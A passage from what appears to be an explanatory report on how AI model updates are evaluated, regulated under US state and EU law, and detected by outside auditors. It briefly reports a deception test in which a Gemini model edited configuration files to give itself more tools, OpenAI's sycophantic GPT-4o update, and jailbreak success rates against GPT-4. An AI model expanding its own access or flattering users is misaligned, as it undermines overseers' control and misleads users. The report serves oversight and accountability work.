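| Image safety | −4.2 | −0.8 | −2.8 |
| Tone | +5.7 | +5.7 | +7.9 |
| Following instructions safely | +12.6 | +4.3 | +10.9 |

The March model hadn't changed, but Google had improved its tests and run them again, and it warned readers not to compare the new scores with those in earlier cards. Someone who missed the warning could conclude that the May model, which scored +10.9 for following instructions, was slightly worse than the model that scored +12.6 in the April card. On the same tests, the May model is much better than the March model, which scored +4.3.

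Google was right to rerun the tests on the older model, because doing so makes a fair comparison possible. But the comparison is clear only to someone who knows that two sets of tests exist, and the April scores remain available in a copy on another website. Google could easily fix most of this by keeping every version of a card online with a list of changes.

### When old results stand in for new ones

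A short document about an update usually relies partly on tests of an earlier model. For the 6 May preview, for example, Google repeated some of its cybersecurity tests and assessed child safety. It didn't repeat its tests on biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, on AI research or on deception, and it marked those results "N/A" in the May model card.

Google reasoned that because the March model had stayed below the alert thresholds in those three areas, a model developed before the next regular round of tests was unlikely to pass both the alert threshold and the critical level. This holds if the gap between the two is larger than the improvement from one round to the next. Outsiders can't easily check that it is, because Google defines the critical levels in words, such as being able to "significantly assist" with high-impact cyberattacks, and not with numbers that could be used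 to calculate the gap.

Cybersecurity is the only area where Google published results for all three stages. Google used 48 challenges, 12 of them at the level of an experienced professional.

| Model | Challenges solved, out of 48 | Hard challenges solved, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| March | 21 | 4 |
| May | 22 | 4 |
| June | 27 | 6 |

The result for May supports Google's assumption that a quick update changes little. The result for June suggests that several updates together can matter more, although part of the increase may come from the method. In June Google gave the model 30 to 50 attempts at each challenge and counted the challenge as solved if one attempt succeeded. For example, a model with a 5% chance of solving a challenge on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in 10 attempts and a 92% chance in 50. The May card doesn't include comparable figures for the earlier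 runs.

Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5*, drew on tests of several versions of the model. It says Google ran its full set of dangerous-capability evaluations because the model was much better than Gemini 2.0 Pro. But the deception results came from the March model, and outside testers worked with the May preview. Google acknowledged that these testers "did not test the final model candidate". 9to5Google reported that the generally available model was unchanged from the 5 June version, so the final candidate was the third preview under a new label.

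The deception results were the most questionable to carry over. In one challenge, the model had to change configuration files to give itself more tools, and the March model succeeded in 42% of attempts. The May update improved coding and the ability to operate other software, the skills this challenge needs. Google may still have been right that the later models were far below the critical level, since the March model had failed most of the other challenges completely. But at least this challenge was worth repeating on the final model.

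There is a good case for short addenda despite these problems. Repeating months of expert biology testing when only the model's tone has changed would waste testers' time. A short document is also quicker to publish and easier to read. If OpenAI had reprinted the whole GPT-5 card for GPT-5.1, readers would have had to search it for the new results.

Old evidence can also be harder to spot in a full card than in an addendum, because a developer could copy a paragraph from the previous card, change the model's name and let readers assume it had rerun the test. Google's "N/A" is less impressive than a table full of numbers, but it doesn't give readers that false impression.

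The risk grows when one addendum follows another, because small changes add up. If version 6's document relies on version 5's, and so on back to version 1, perhaps nobody has run the original test on a model similar to version 6. A reader could discover this only by following the references back through five documents, some of which the company may have revised.

Relying on an earlier model is less of a problem when a developer uses it only to choose the test questions. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI used the pattern of people's conversations with GPT-5.2 Thinking to estimate how often the new model would break its content rules. It estimated that 99.9534% of responses wouldn't violate the harassment policy, or that about one in 2,100 would, before any other safety filters. The estimate is about the new model, but it could be wrong if people use that model differently from the old one.

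Addenda would be much safer if developers listed the exact snapshot and test date beside each result and explained why they hadn't repeated older tests. Developers already have this information, so including it would require little more than an extra column in a table. These details would also show readers when a model had been updated several times since its last full assessment.

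## What do laws and public commitments require when a model is updated?

California and the European Union require developers of the most powerful models to report on a new model's risks by the day of its release, even if they call it a preview. New York and Illinois will do so from January 2027. But after an update, a developer must report again only if the update changes the model enough, and under all of these laws the developer is the first to judge whether it does.

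| Instrument | Does a public preview count as a release? | When does a changed model need a new report? | Who decides? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Yes, if "significant" | When the new version is itself a significant release | The company |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Apparently, but "deploying" has no definition | No specific rule | The company |
| California's SB 53 | Yes | When the developer has "substantially modified" it | The developer, by criteria it publishes |
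| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | As in California | The developer, unless the state makes more detailed rules |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Yes | As in California | The developer, with outside audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Yes | When the reasons for accepting its risks no longer hold, and usually every six months for top models | The developer, supervised by the EU's AI Office |

### The White House and Seoul commitments

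In July 2023 seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, voluntarily committed at the White House to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases", with the results of safety evaluations. This applied only to models more powerful overall than the current industry frontier, and the commitments document gave GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples of that frontier.

The commitments contain no exception for previews or experimental models. Google's first release of Gemini 2.5 Pro was public, and the company's leading model would reasonably count as significant. But the companies didn't promise to publish by a particular date, so Google could argue that a report three weeks later still kept the promise.

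The companies also left open whether "current" meant July 2023 or the day of each release. GPT-4.1 was more powerful than GPT-4 but weaker in many respects than other models on sale in April 2025, so it needed a report only under the first reading. That reading would by now cover even small, cheap models, while the second would exempt any company whose new flagship was less powerful than a competitor's. Neither reading helps much with updates, because nobody defined how much a model had to change for its release to be "significant".

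In May 2024, 16 companies made broader commitments at a summit in Seoul. They promised to assess the risks of their frontier models before deployment and throughout the models' lifecycle, and to be publicly transparent about how they did so. In principle, this covers previews and updates. But the companies didn't promise a report for each model, and they could withhold sensitive commercial information. The British parliamentarians who accused Google of breaking these commitments had a good argument that it had gone against their purpose, but the commitments set no deadline.

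### What "deploy" means in the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the state's RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use almost the same words.

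All three laws define deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. This definition applies whether or not the developer considers the model finished. A single outside company is a third party, so an invitation-only preview can count as deployment.

A developer can send an unfinished checkpoint to outside testers without first publishing a report, because access given mainly for "developing or evaluating" the model is exempt. A developer might try to use this exception for an experimental release too, by arguing that it wants feedback. That argument could work for fifty invited testers, but it is much less convincing for a free app with millions of users, most of whom want help with an essay or a spreadsheet, and even less convincing when customers are paying.

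The Illinois General Assembly added "researching" to the exception, but the word covers only research on the model itself, not a laboratory's use of a preview to study cancer.

### What "substantially modified" means

None of the three legislatures defined "substantially modified". The law firm Crowell & Moring notes the missing definition in the Illinois act in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. California instead requires large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide when a modified model needs a new report.

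A large developer that fails to follow its own framework breaks California's law, which gives companies' own triggers for retesting some legal weight. Suppose a company promises in its framework to issue a report whenever an update raises a model's score on a hacking test by five points. If it then releases such an update without a report, the state has a simple case. But if the company promises a report after any change that it "considers significant", the state would have to show that the company did consider the change significant. A company therefore takes on more legal risk by writing specific triggers than by writing vague ones.

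A company can also change its criterion, but it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. By then, an update that the old criterion would have covered may already be in use. Smaller developers of frontier models also have to report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework explaining what they count as one.

The laws don't make clear whether a change made without retraining, such as giving a model new tools or letting it reason for longer, counts as modifying the model. A state could argue that the result is a substantially modified version, but the developer could reply that it had changed only the product around the model.

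The laws are more precise about computation. The threshold of 10²⁶ operations applies to the total used in the original training and all later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. If a developer used 0.90 × 10²⁶ operations for the original training and 0.02 × 10²⁶ for each monthly update, the sixth update would bring the total to 1.02 × 10²⁶. The model would then become a frontier model, and the developer would presumably have to produce a report. No legislature required developers to add up small changes in this way when deciding whether a model had been "substantially modified".

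A separate Illinois bill from February 2026, *SB3444*, sets a clearer standard. It would waive some of its requirements if the developer doesn't reasonably foresee any "material difference" in capabilities or risks between a model and one it has already evaluated. This gives developers a fixed point of comparison, but it relies on their forecast, which may be wrong in the cases where testing would have been useful.

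### What a new report has to contain

The transparency report that California law requires can be short. It must include contact information, the model's release date, the languages and types of output it supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on its use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and explain how far outside evaluators were involved. A model card that contains all this information meets the requirement.

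The assessments are those the developer carries out under its own framework, so the law doesn't specify which tests a modified model must take or pass. If a company's framework calls for three automated tests of a point release, a summary of those three would apparently satisfy the law.

The law also defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly, as the risk that a model could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a biological attack. OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 could well have counted as a substantial modification if the law had applied to it, but OpenAI could have met the requirements with a report that never mentioned sycophancy.

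### Differences in New York and Illinois

New York may eventually define what counts as a substantial modification. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* explains that the state's new office for frontier AI, inside the Department of Financial Services, can make rules to carry out the act. The New York State Senate also asks large developers to describe their procedures "in detail", a phrase missing from California's law. The office could use that phrase to reject a criterion as vague as "significant".

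Illinois has the strongest outside check. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year to examine whether they complied with the act's framework and reporting rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and so could ask why a company published nothing about a particular update. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings. The developer chooses and pays the auditor, but may not make payment depend on the result.

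Illinois' frontier AI safety act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its duties on frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The duty to report on new and substantially modified models has no later starting date, so it seems to apply from 2027. For that year, developers would have to report on substantial modifications before Illinois requires a framework that defines them. In practice, large developers can use the frameworks they already publish for California.

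### The European rules

The EU's AI Act applies when a company places a model on the market, which means first supplying it in the EU in the course of business, whether or not customers pay. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines give examples such as offering a model through an API or building it into a public chatbot. The Act exempts research and testing before a model is placed on the market, but this exemption doesn't cover a public preview.

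The Act's strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so the Act may cover some smaller models that the state laws do not.

Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins with its large initial training run and includes everything the same provider later does to the model. If a company builds versions 3, 3.1 and 3.2 by giving the same initial model different post-training, the guidelines count them as one model placed on the market, despite their separate names. The provider must keep the model's documentation up to date throughout its lifecycle.

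Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into line with the EU AI Act. A version released in 2026 would apparently get the same deadline if it came from the same initial training run as one of those older models. Outsiders can rarely check whether it did, because companies seldom disclose which of their models share a training run.

The safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI contains the details for updates. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show compliance another way.

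A company that follows the code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, by the time it places a model on the market. The report explains why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can send a shorter interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later.

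The company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the justification no longer holds. The code's examples include material changes in the model's abilities through more post-training, new tools or more computation at the time of use. The code therefore covers changes to tools and reasoning time, which the American laws don't clearly cover. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish a full risk assessment and the updated report before customers get the updated model.

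Between full assessments, the company runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it has chosen in advance. A trigger point could be a certain amount of extra training or number of months. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the code's standards for full ones, but a worrying result should lead to a deeper assessment.

The company must also send an updated report at least every six months for its most capable models, with exceptions that OpenAI has copied into its own rules. One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To use this exception, the company must foresee no materially different dangers, find no material increase in scores on relevant quick benchmarks, and know of no other difference likely to raise the risk. The reference model must have completed a full assessment or have been on the market before the code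 was published.

This requirement prevents much of the drift that the state laws allow, because an update that got only quick tests can't serve as the reference. The exception for models older than the code is weaker, because some of them were tested much less.

Regulators learn more under the European system than under the American ones, but the public may learn less. Under the code, companies have to publish summaries of their Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. California requires developers to publish the report on their websites.

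### Penalties and enforcement

The table shows the requirements as of December 2026. The dates for California law come from the law firm ZwillGen, and those for New York law come from *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's penalties come from BillTrack50, which tracks legislation.

| Law | Takes effect | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
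| New York | 1 January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 (frameworks and audits a year later) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 (Commission's power to fine from 2 August 2026) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

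The American fines are small for the companies most likely to face them. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion earns $1 million in about eleven minutes. The maximum European fine for the same company would be $1.5 billion. But a state lawsuit could embarrass a company and force it to produce internal documents about its updates, and the company might mind that more than the fine.

In California and Illinois, only the state's attorney general can sue for these penalties, and only large developers are liable for them. An attorney general may have trouble learning about a small update, and would most likely hear of it from an employee. California law protects staff who work on serious safety risks from retaliation for reporting their company if they have reasonable cause to believe it has broken the law.

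As of December 2026, no regulator appears to have publicly penalised a developer for failing to report an update, and no formal complaint about such a failure appears to be public. California's law has been in force for less than a year, and the Commission has been able to fine these developers for only four months. It's too early to tell whether this is because companies are reporting every update they should or because nobody has checked.

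### A flagship that never leaves preview

Suppose a large developer trains a new flagship model with enough computation to fall under all four laws, and releases it in all these places on 1 February 2027. It sells the model as a preview for 111 days, the same length of time Google offered Gemini 3 Pro Preview, and withdraws it on 23 May without calling it finished.

The developer must report in all three states by 1 February. It must also complete a Model Report in the EU by the same day, or by 22 February if it qualifies for the extra time. The model's label and short life don't change these obligations. If the developer waited for general availability before publishing, as Google said it would do with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would never publish and would break all four laws.

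Suppose the developer redirects the preview's name to a successor on 23 May. The states require a separate report for the successor if it is new or substantially modified. In the EU, a successor with its own initial training run is a new model and needs a full assessment. A post-trained version of the first model legally counts as the same model, and the next six-monthly report is due around 1 August, even though customers can no longer use the version described in the first report.

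### A monthly update behind one alias

Suppose another large developer releases a fully documented model on 1 February 2027. On the first day of each following month, it post-trains the model further and points the same alias to the new version. By 1 January 2028 it has made eleven updates.

Each switch makes a new version available to customers, so it counts as a deployment under the state laws even though the name stays the same. The developer doesn't need to publish a report for every switch. If, under its framework, the developer compares each version with the previous month's, it might judge all eleven changes too small to report and publish nothing all year. If it compares each version with the last one it reported on, the same updates might lead to three or four reports. The state laws appear to allow both approaches, although New York could rule out the first, and an Illinois auditor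 might object to it.

If a court decided that all eleven updates were substantial and that each missing report was a separate violation, the maximum fine would be $11 million in California and $31 million in New York or Illinois. The laws require a developer to publish its report on a substantial update "clearly and conspicuously", but the developer can make any number of smaller updates without telling anyone.

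The EU's rules are harder to avoid by splitting a change into small updates. The developer would run its lighter tests when an update reached one of its trigger points. If an update seriously weakened the argument in the Model Report, the developer would have to finish a new assessment before switching the alias. Otherwise, if this is one of its most capable models, the developer would have to provide an updated report around 1 August covering everything since February.

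The developer shouldn't be able to avoid that report by using the code's exception for companies that will release a more capable model within a month, even though it always has a better version nearly ready. The exception requires a new model, and under the Commission's guidelines the monthly versions are all the same model. The developer could still use the "similarly safe" exception, but only if the August version was no more dangerous than a suitable reference model, such as the February version.

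### How the FDA approves changes in advance

Makers of AI medical devices have a similar problem when they want to improve a device that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has already authorised. Normally, a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness needs another application. In December 2022 Congress let the FDA approve predetermined change control plans, which describe future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. Once the FDA approves a plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

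Under the guidance that the FDA finalised in December 2024, a plan has three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the data it will use and the results a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the manufacturer will control the risks

For example, a company might sell software that looks for strokes in brain scans. Its plan could allow it to release versions retrained on images from new types of scanner, provided that each version still finds at least 95% of strokes in a fixed set of test scans. If the company wants the software to look for tumours as well, it has to apply again, because that would change what the device is for.

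An agency could keep pace with AI releases by approving one plan and letting the developer make many updates under it. The FDA aims to decide on the most common type of device application within 90 days of review time, but Gemini 3.7 Flash was in service for only 56 days, so no agency could review each version of such a model in the ordinary way.

General-purpose models fit the rest of the scheme poorly because nobody can list all the ways an update might affect their users, who may ask for legal advice, computer code or comfort after a death. A stroke detector is easier to test because it does one task and every test scan has a correct answer. The plan would also have to include the right tests. If a regulator had approved OpenAI's checks of early 2025 as a plan, the sycophantic GPT-4o update would probably have passed.

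A plan could still work for narrow changes, such as shorter answers or support for another language. The developer could promise that scores on dangerous-capability tests would stay within a set distance of those of the last fully assessed version, and that each update would go first to a small share of users. An update outside those limits would need a new assessment. The EU's AI Act already has a similar rule for high-risk AI systems that keep learning, such as some used in hiring, but not for general-purpose models. The AI Office receives Model Reports, but developers don't need approval from it or from any of the three states before releasing an update.

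The FDA's ordinary rules may be easier to copy. The manufacturer makes the first decision about whether a change is significant, much as an AI developer does under SB 53. But if it decides a change doesn't need a new application, it has to record its reasons, and FDA inspectors can later ask to see them. A legislature could require the same short record for every update to a frontier model, including updates the developer publishes nothing about.

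## How can outsiders tell that a model has changed?

Outsiders can detect many changes by sending a model the same prompts at different times and comparing its answers. Researchers have made such tests cheap enough to run every hour and have found dozens of changes that providers hadn't explained. But the tests work much better through an API than in an app, and they rarely show what changed or whether the model has become more dangerous.

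### The 2023 study of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5

The first well-known attempt came in July 2023, when Chen, Zaharia and Zou published *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, which compared the March and June snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. They gave both versions of each model the same prompts at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less random. The table gives some results, in percent, from the later version of their paper.

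| Task | Questions | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telling prime numbers from composite ones | 1,000 | 84.0 | 51.1 | 49.6 | 76.2 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | 500 | 83.6 | 35.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Sensitive questions answered | 100 | 21.0 | 5.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| The same questions with a jailbreak | 100 | 78.0 | 31.0 | 100.0 | 96.0 |
| Code that passed an online judge | 50 | 52.0 | 10.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
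| The same code without extra text | 50 | 52.0 | 70.0 | 46.0 | 48.0 |

(A number is happy if you eventually reach 1 by repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals.)

GPT-4 also answered far fewer opinion survey questions, down from 97.6% in March to 22.1% in June. On questions that required several searches of Wikipedia, its score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, partly because the March version often didn't follow the format the search software needed. Its score on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers changed, so the June version had corrected some mistakes and made new ones.

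Some of these differences could have been due to chance, since a model can give different answers when asked the same question twice. Chen and colleagues checked this for GPT-3.5 by running each version twice on the opinion survey. Answers changed between runs on 2.8% of questions for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, while answers differed between the two versions on 27%. Later statistical tests rely on the same kind of comparison.

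The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI offered under different dated names, so it couldn't reveal a silent update. But it showed how much a model could change between snapshots without OpenAI describing the changes. The programmer Simon Willison thought these undescribed changes might matter more than the test scores. In comments to a journalist, which he reposted on his blog in *20th July 2023* (Willison, 2023), he asked how anyone could build dependable software on a platform that changed in undocumented ways every few months.

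### Lost ability or changed behaviour?

The paper's most widely reported result was a fall in GPT-4's accuracy on prime numbers. The first version gave a fall from 97.6% to 2.4%, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported. The later version gives a much smaller fall for the same models, from 84.0% to 51.1%.

The results differ between the two versions of the paper because the questions changed. Chen and colleagues first tested the models on 500 primes, then added 500 composite numbers, which have divisors other than 1 and themselves. The June model called almost every number composite, so it was wrong about nearly all the primes and right about nearly all the composites. If both versions used the same primes, the June model got 12 primes and 499 composites right, or 511 out of 1,000, and the March model got 488 primes and 352 composites right, or 840 out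 of 1,000.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) had spotted the problem in the first version. They tested the models on 500 composite numbers. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime", and the June version almost always guessed "composite". They concluded that the two versions were equally bad at the task and that only the default guess had changed.

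Narayanan and Kapoor also argued, more broadly, that many people had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. A model gets most of its abilities from its initial training, while later fine-tuning mainly affects whether it uses them for a particular prompt. In a talk that October, they said people needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability.

The June version of GPT-4 put formatting marks around its code, and the online judge rejected code that contained them. Once Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June version's code passed 70% of the time, compared with 52% for the March version. GPT-4 had become better at solving these problems but worse at following the instruction to provide only code.

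The criticism is slightly overstated for the prime-number test. Narayanan and Kapoor used hard composites, each the product of two primes with no factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from the range 1,000 to 20,000, where about 82% of composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could apparently identify many of these easy cases. An instruction to reason step by step also raised its accuracy from 59.6% to 84.0%. The June version did not follow the instruction, and its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 in March.

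A change in behaviour can still be a serious problem for users. If a company's software runs GPT-4's code automatically, an update that adds formatting marks breaks the software, even if the code is good. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted this and warned that such changes make it hard to build reliable products.

A model that stops showing an ability may still have it, and assuming otherwise is the more dangerous mistake in safety testing. By June, GPT-4 had become more cautious and directly answered only 5% of the sensitive questions, but it answered 31% when Chen and colleagues added the jailbreak.

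### How many questions does a comparison need?

Smaller changes are much harder to detect. Suppose a model answers 80% of a certain kind of question correctly, and an update reduces this to 75%. A tester wants no more than a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed (the significance level) and an 80% chance of noticing the fall if it is real (the power). The number of questions needed for each version is roughly:

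n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25) ÷ 0.05² ≈ 1,090

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. The expression in the second bracket measures how much the results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. The tester needs about 1,100 independent prompts per version. With 50 prompts, the number of coding problems in the 2023 study, the tester would have only about a 9% chance of detecting the fall. Detecting a fall half as large, to 77.5%, would take about 4,200 prompts per version.

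Giving both versions of a model the same questions can reduce the number needed to detect a change. If 7.5% of questions go from right to wrong and 2.5% go from wrong to right, accuracy falls by five percentage points, and a test that compares only the questions whose results changed needs about 310 questions in total to detect the fall. Asking 100 questions eleven times each is not equivalent to asking 1,100 different questions, because the answers to a repeated question are not independent.

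Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A tester who runs a test every day at the 5% significance level can expect about 18 a year even if the model never changes. A stricter level reduces false alarms but requires more prompts to detect the same change.

Running benchmarks repeatedly soon becomes expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a project called DailyBench, which ran a set of benchmarks on five models four times a day. It cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days. Most later researchers therefore looked for any difference in what a model writes instead of marking its answers right or wrong.

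### Comparing two samples of text

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a test that needs only the text of a model's answers. The tester compares a sample of answers from the API with a sample from a reference, such as published weights running on the tester's own computer. For a closed model, the reference can be answers saved earlier from the same API.

In their main experiments, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia. They collected an average of 10 answers per prompt from each source, up to 50 tokens long. The test then has three steps:

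1. Compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and count the positions where both have the same token.
2. Calculate a distance by adding the average similarity within each sample and subtracting twice the average similarity between the samples.
3. Mix the two samples, divide them at random many times, and recalculate the distance each time.

The last step is a permutation test. Suppose answers match in 12 positions on average within each sample but in 10 between samples. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10 = 4. If only 3 of 1,000 random divisions of the pooled answers produce a distance of 4 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester can be fairly confident that the two sources differ.

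The test had a median power of 77.4% against models with a watermark and models that Gao and colleagues had quantised. Quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely, which makes it cheaper to run. The false-alarm rate was about 5%, as intended. But the power varied a lot. The test flagged Llama 3.1 8B only 8% of the time when its weights were stored in 8 bits, a fairly mild form of quantisation.

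Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each a particular company's service for a particular model. Nine companies were selling access to four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. The test found that 11 of the 31 endpoints differed from Meta's published weights. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the companies that passed. The paper discloses this and says that he did the work at Stanford and that no provider saw the results before publication.)

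The test can't distinguish deliberate cost-cutting from a bug or a different setting, so these results don't mean that the companies behind those 11 endpoints were cheating. An endpoint can also differ from the reference without giving worse answers. But only two providers had disclosed changes that would affect the model's output, so most customers had no way to know that their endpoint differed.

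The method can also miss some differences, because it compares words position by position. Suppose one model answers "good morning" half the time and "bad evening" the other half, while another splits its answers equally between "good evening" and "bad morning". Both models use each word equally often in each position, so the measured distance between them is zero. Real models are unlikely to differ so neatly, but passing the test still doesn't prove that two models are identical.

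*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes an audit that applied the test to three "shadow APIs", which resell access to other companies' models. On maths and science questions, the answers from one reseller's GPT-5 and GPT-4o mini differed measurably from those of the official models. According to the paper, passing the test doesn't certify that a service is honest, because the test covers only the answers in the sample.

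### Ranking answers against a local copy

A dishonest provider could try to recognise test prompts and send only those to the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to recognise because it uses ordinary prompts and sends each one to the API only once.

The tester also runs an authentic copy of the model and generates many answers to each prompt. The tester scores each answer by how unlikely its words are according to that copy, then finds where the API's answer ranks among the local ones. If the models are the same, the API's answer should be equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. With 100 prompts, about 10 API answers should fall in each tenth of the ranking. If 30 fall in the tenth with the least likely words, the API is probably serving something else. Zhu and colleagues use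 a standard statistical test to decide, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

They report that their method found substitutions more often than Gao and colleagues' distance measure did with the same number of API calls, including when a provider mixed answers from two models. A small enough mixture can still go undetected. If a provider sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model, a sample of 100 answers will include only about 5 from it, too few to change the overall pattern much.

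The method's main limitation is that the tester needs the model's weights. It works for companies that host Llama, but not for GPT, Claude or the main Gemini models, because only the developers and perhaps their cloud partners have those weights.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the token the model chose along with the probabilities it gave to the most likely next tokens. These probabilities contain much more information than the text. If an update lowered a token's probability from 62% to 60%, an outsider would need thousands of answers to notice the change from the text alone.

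Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues used this to make a very cheap test. They send the letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the log probabilities of up to 20 candidate tokens. These vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, because the computation depends on the hardware and on which other requests the server is handling. They therefore repeat the request, average each token's log probability, and compare the averages from two periods with a permutation test.

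They tested their method on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a changed model scores higher on the test than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The method's AUC was 0.915, and it could often detect a single step of fine-tuning. It was less successful with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less.

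Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 endpoints from 10 providers, most of them hourly, over more than four months in 2025. They counted a change only when the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. This rule reduces false alarms but could miss an update introduced gradually. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with published weights. When they asked some providers about earlier suspected changes, Lambda and Nebius replied that they couldn't share details, and xAI and Fireworks didn't reply.

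The researchers found no changes in the 19 OpenAI endpoints over a combined 6.9 years of observation. One of these was the dated snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, so the result is some independent evidence that OpenAI keeps its promise not to change snapshots. The researchers did flag a change in GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure, but the test can't show whether the model or the equipment running it had changed.

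A provider can easily block this method by not returning probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned probabilities. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began requiring GPT-4.1 requests through OpenRouter to allow at least 16 tokens of output, which made one-token tests impossible there. A provider could also store its old response to "x" and keep returning it after an update, though a tester could avoid this by changing the prompt.

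### Prompts with two equally likely answers

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that gets similar results without the probabilities. It looks for "border inputs", prompts for which two candidates for the first token of the response are almost equally likely.

At a temperature close to zero, a model nearly always picks the token with the highest score, but if two tokens tie for the highest, it picks each about half the time. If their scores differ by d and the temperature is T, the leading token's probability is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−d/T)). At a temperature of 0.01, a tiny update that moves two tied scores apart by 0.05 raises one token's probability from 50% to 99.3%. If one token already leads by 1, another 0.05 makes no visible difference.

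The tester first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then collects 50 answers to each of five such prompts, and sends each of the five three more times at each check. If the model has changed, many of the prompts will now produce only one answer.

Three repetitions are few enough for chance to matter. For a prompt with two equally likely answers, all three will be the same 25% of the time (2 × 0.5³), even if the model hasn't changed. Using five prompts largely solves this, because all five would give three matching answers by chance only about 0.1% of the time.

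Using only the endpoints' answers, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could confirm one of these from the public changelog of Together AI, a hosting company. On 29 January 2026, Together had redirected a name for Mistral's 7-billion-parameter model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

The test fails when a model reasons before answering and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token. This happened with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models on Amazon's cloud service. It seriously limits the test's use for tracking the strongest models, many of which reason before they answer. Chauvin and colleagues also chose endpoints that cost at most $0.50 per million tokens on average, so their results may not apply to expensive flagship models.

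The table compares the methods. Costs are for testing one endpoint every hour for a year at GPT-4.1's prices.

| Method | What the tester needs | Yearly cost | AUC for small changes | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on 100 algebra questions | Answers | $332 | 0.88 | Changes that don't affect the scores |
| Distance between samples of text | Answers and a reference sample | $146 | 0.67 | Mild changes, or special treatment of test prompts |
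| Rank-based test | One answer per prompt and a local copy | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | Closed weights, or substitution in few requests |
| Token probabilities | Probabilities for one token | $0.14 | 0.92 | Withheld probabilities, or stored answers |
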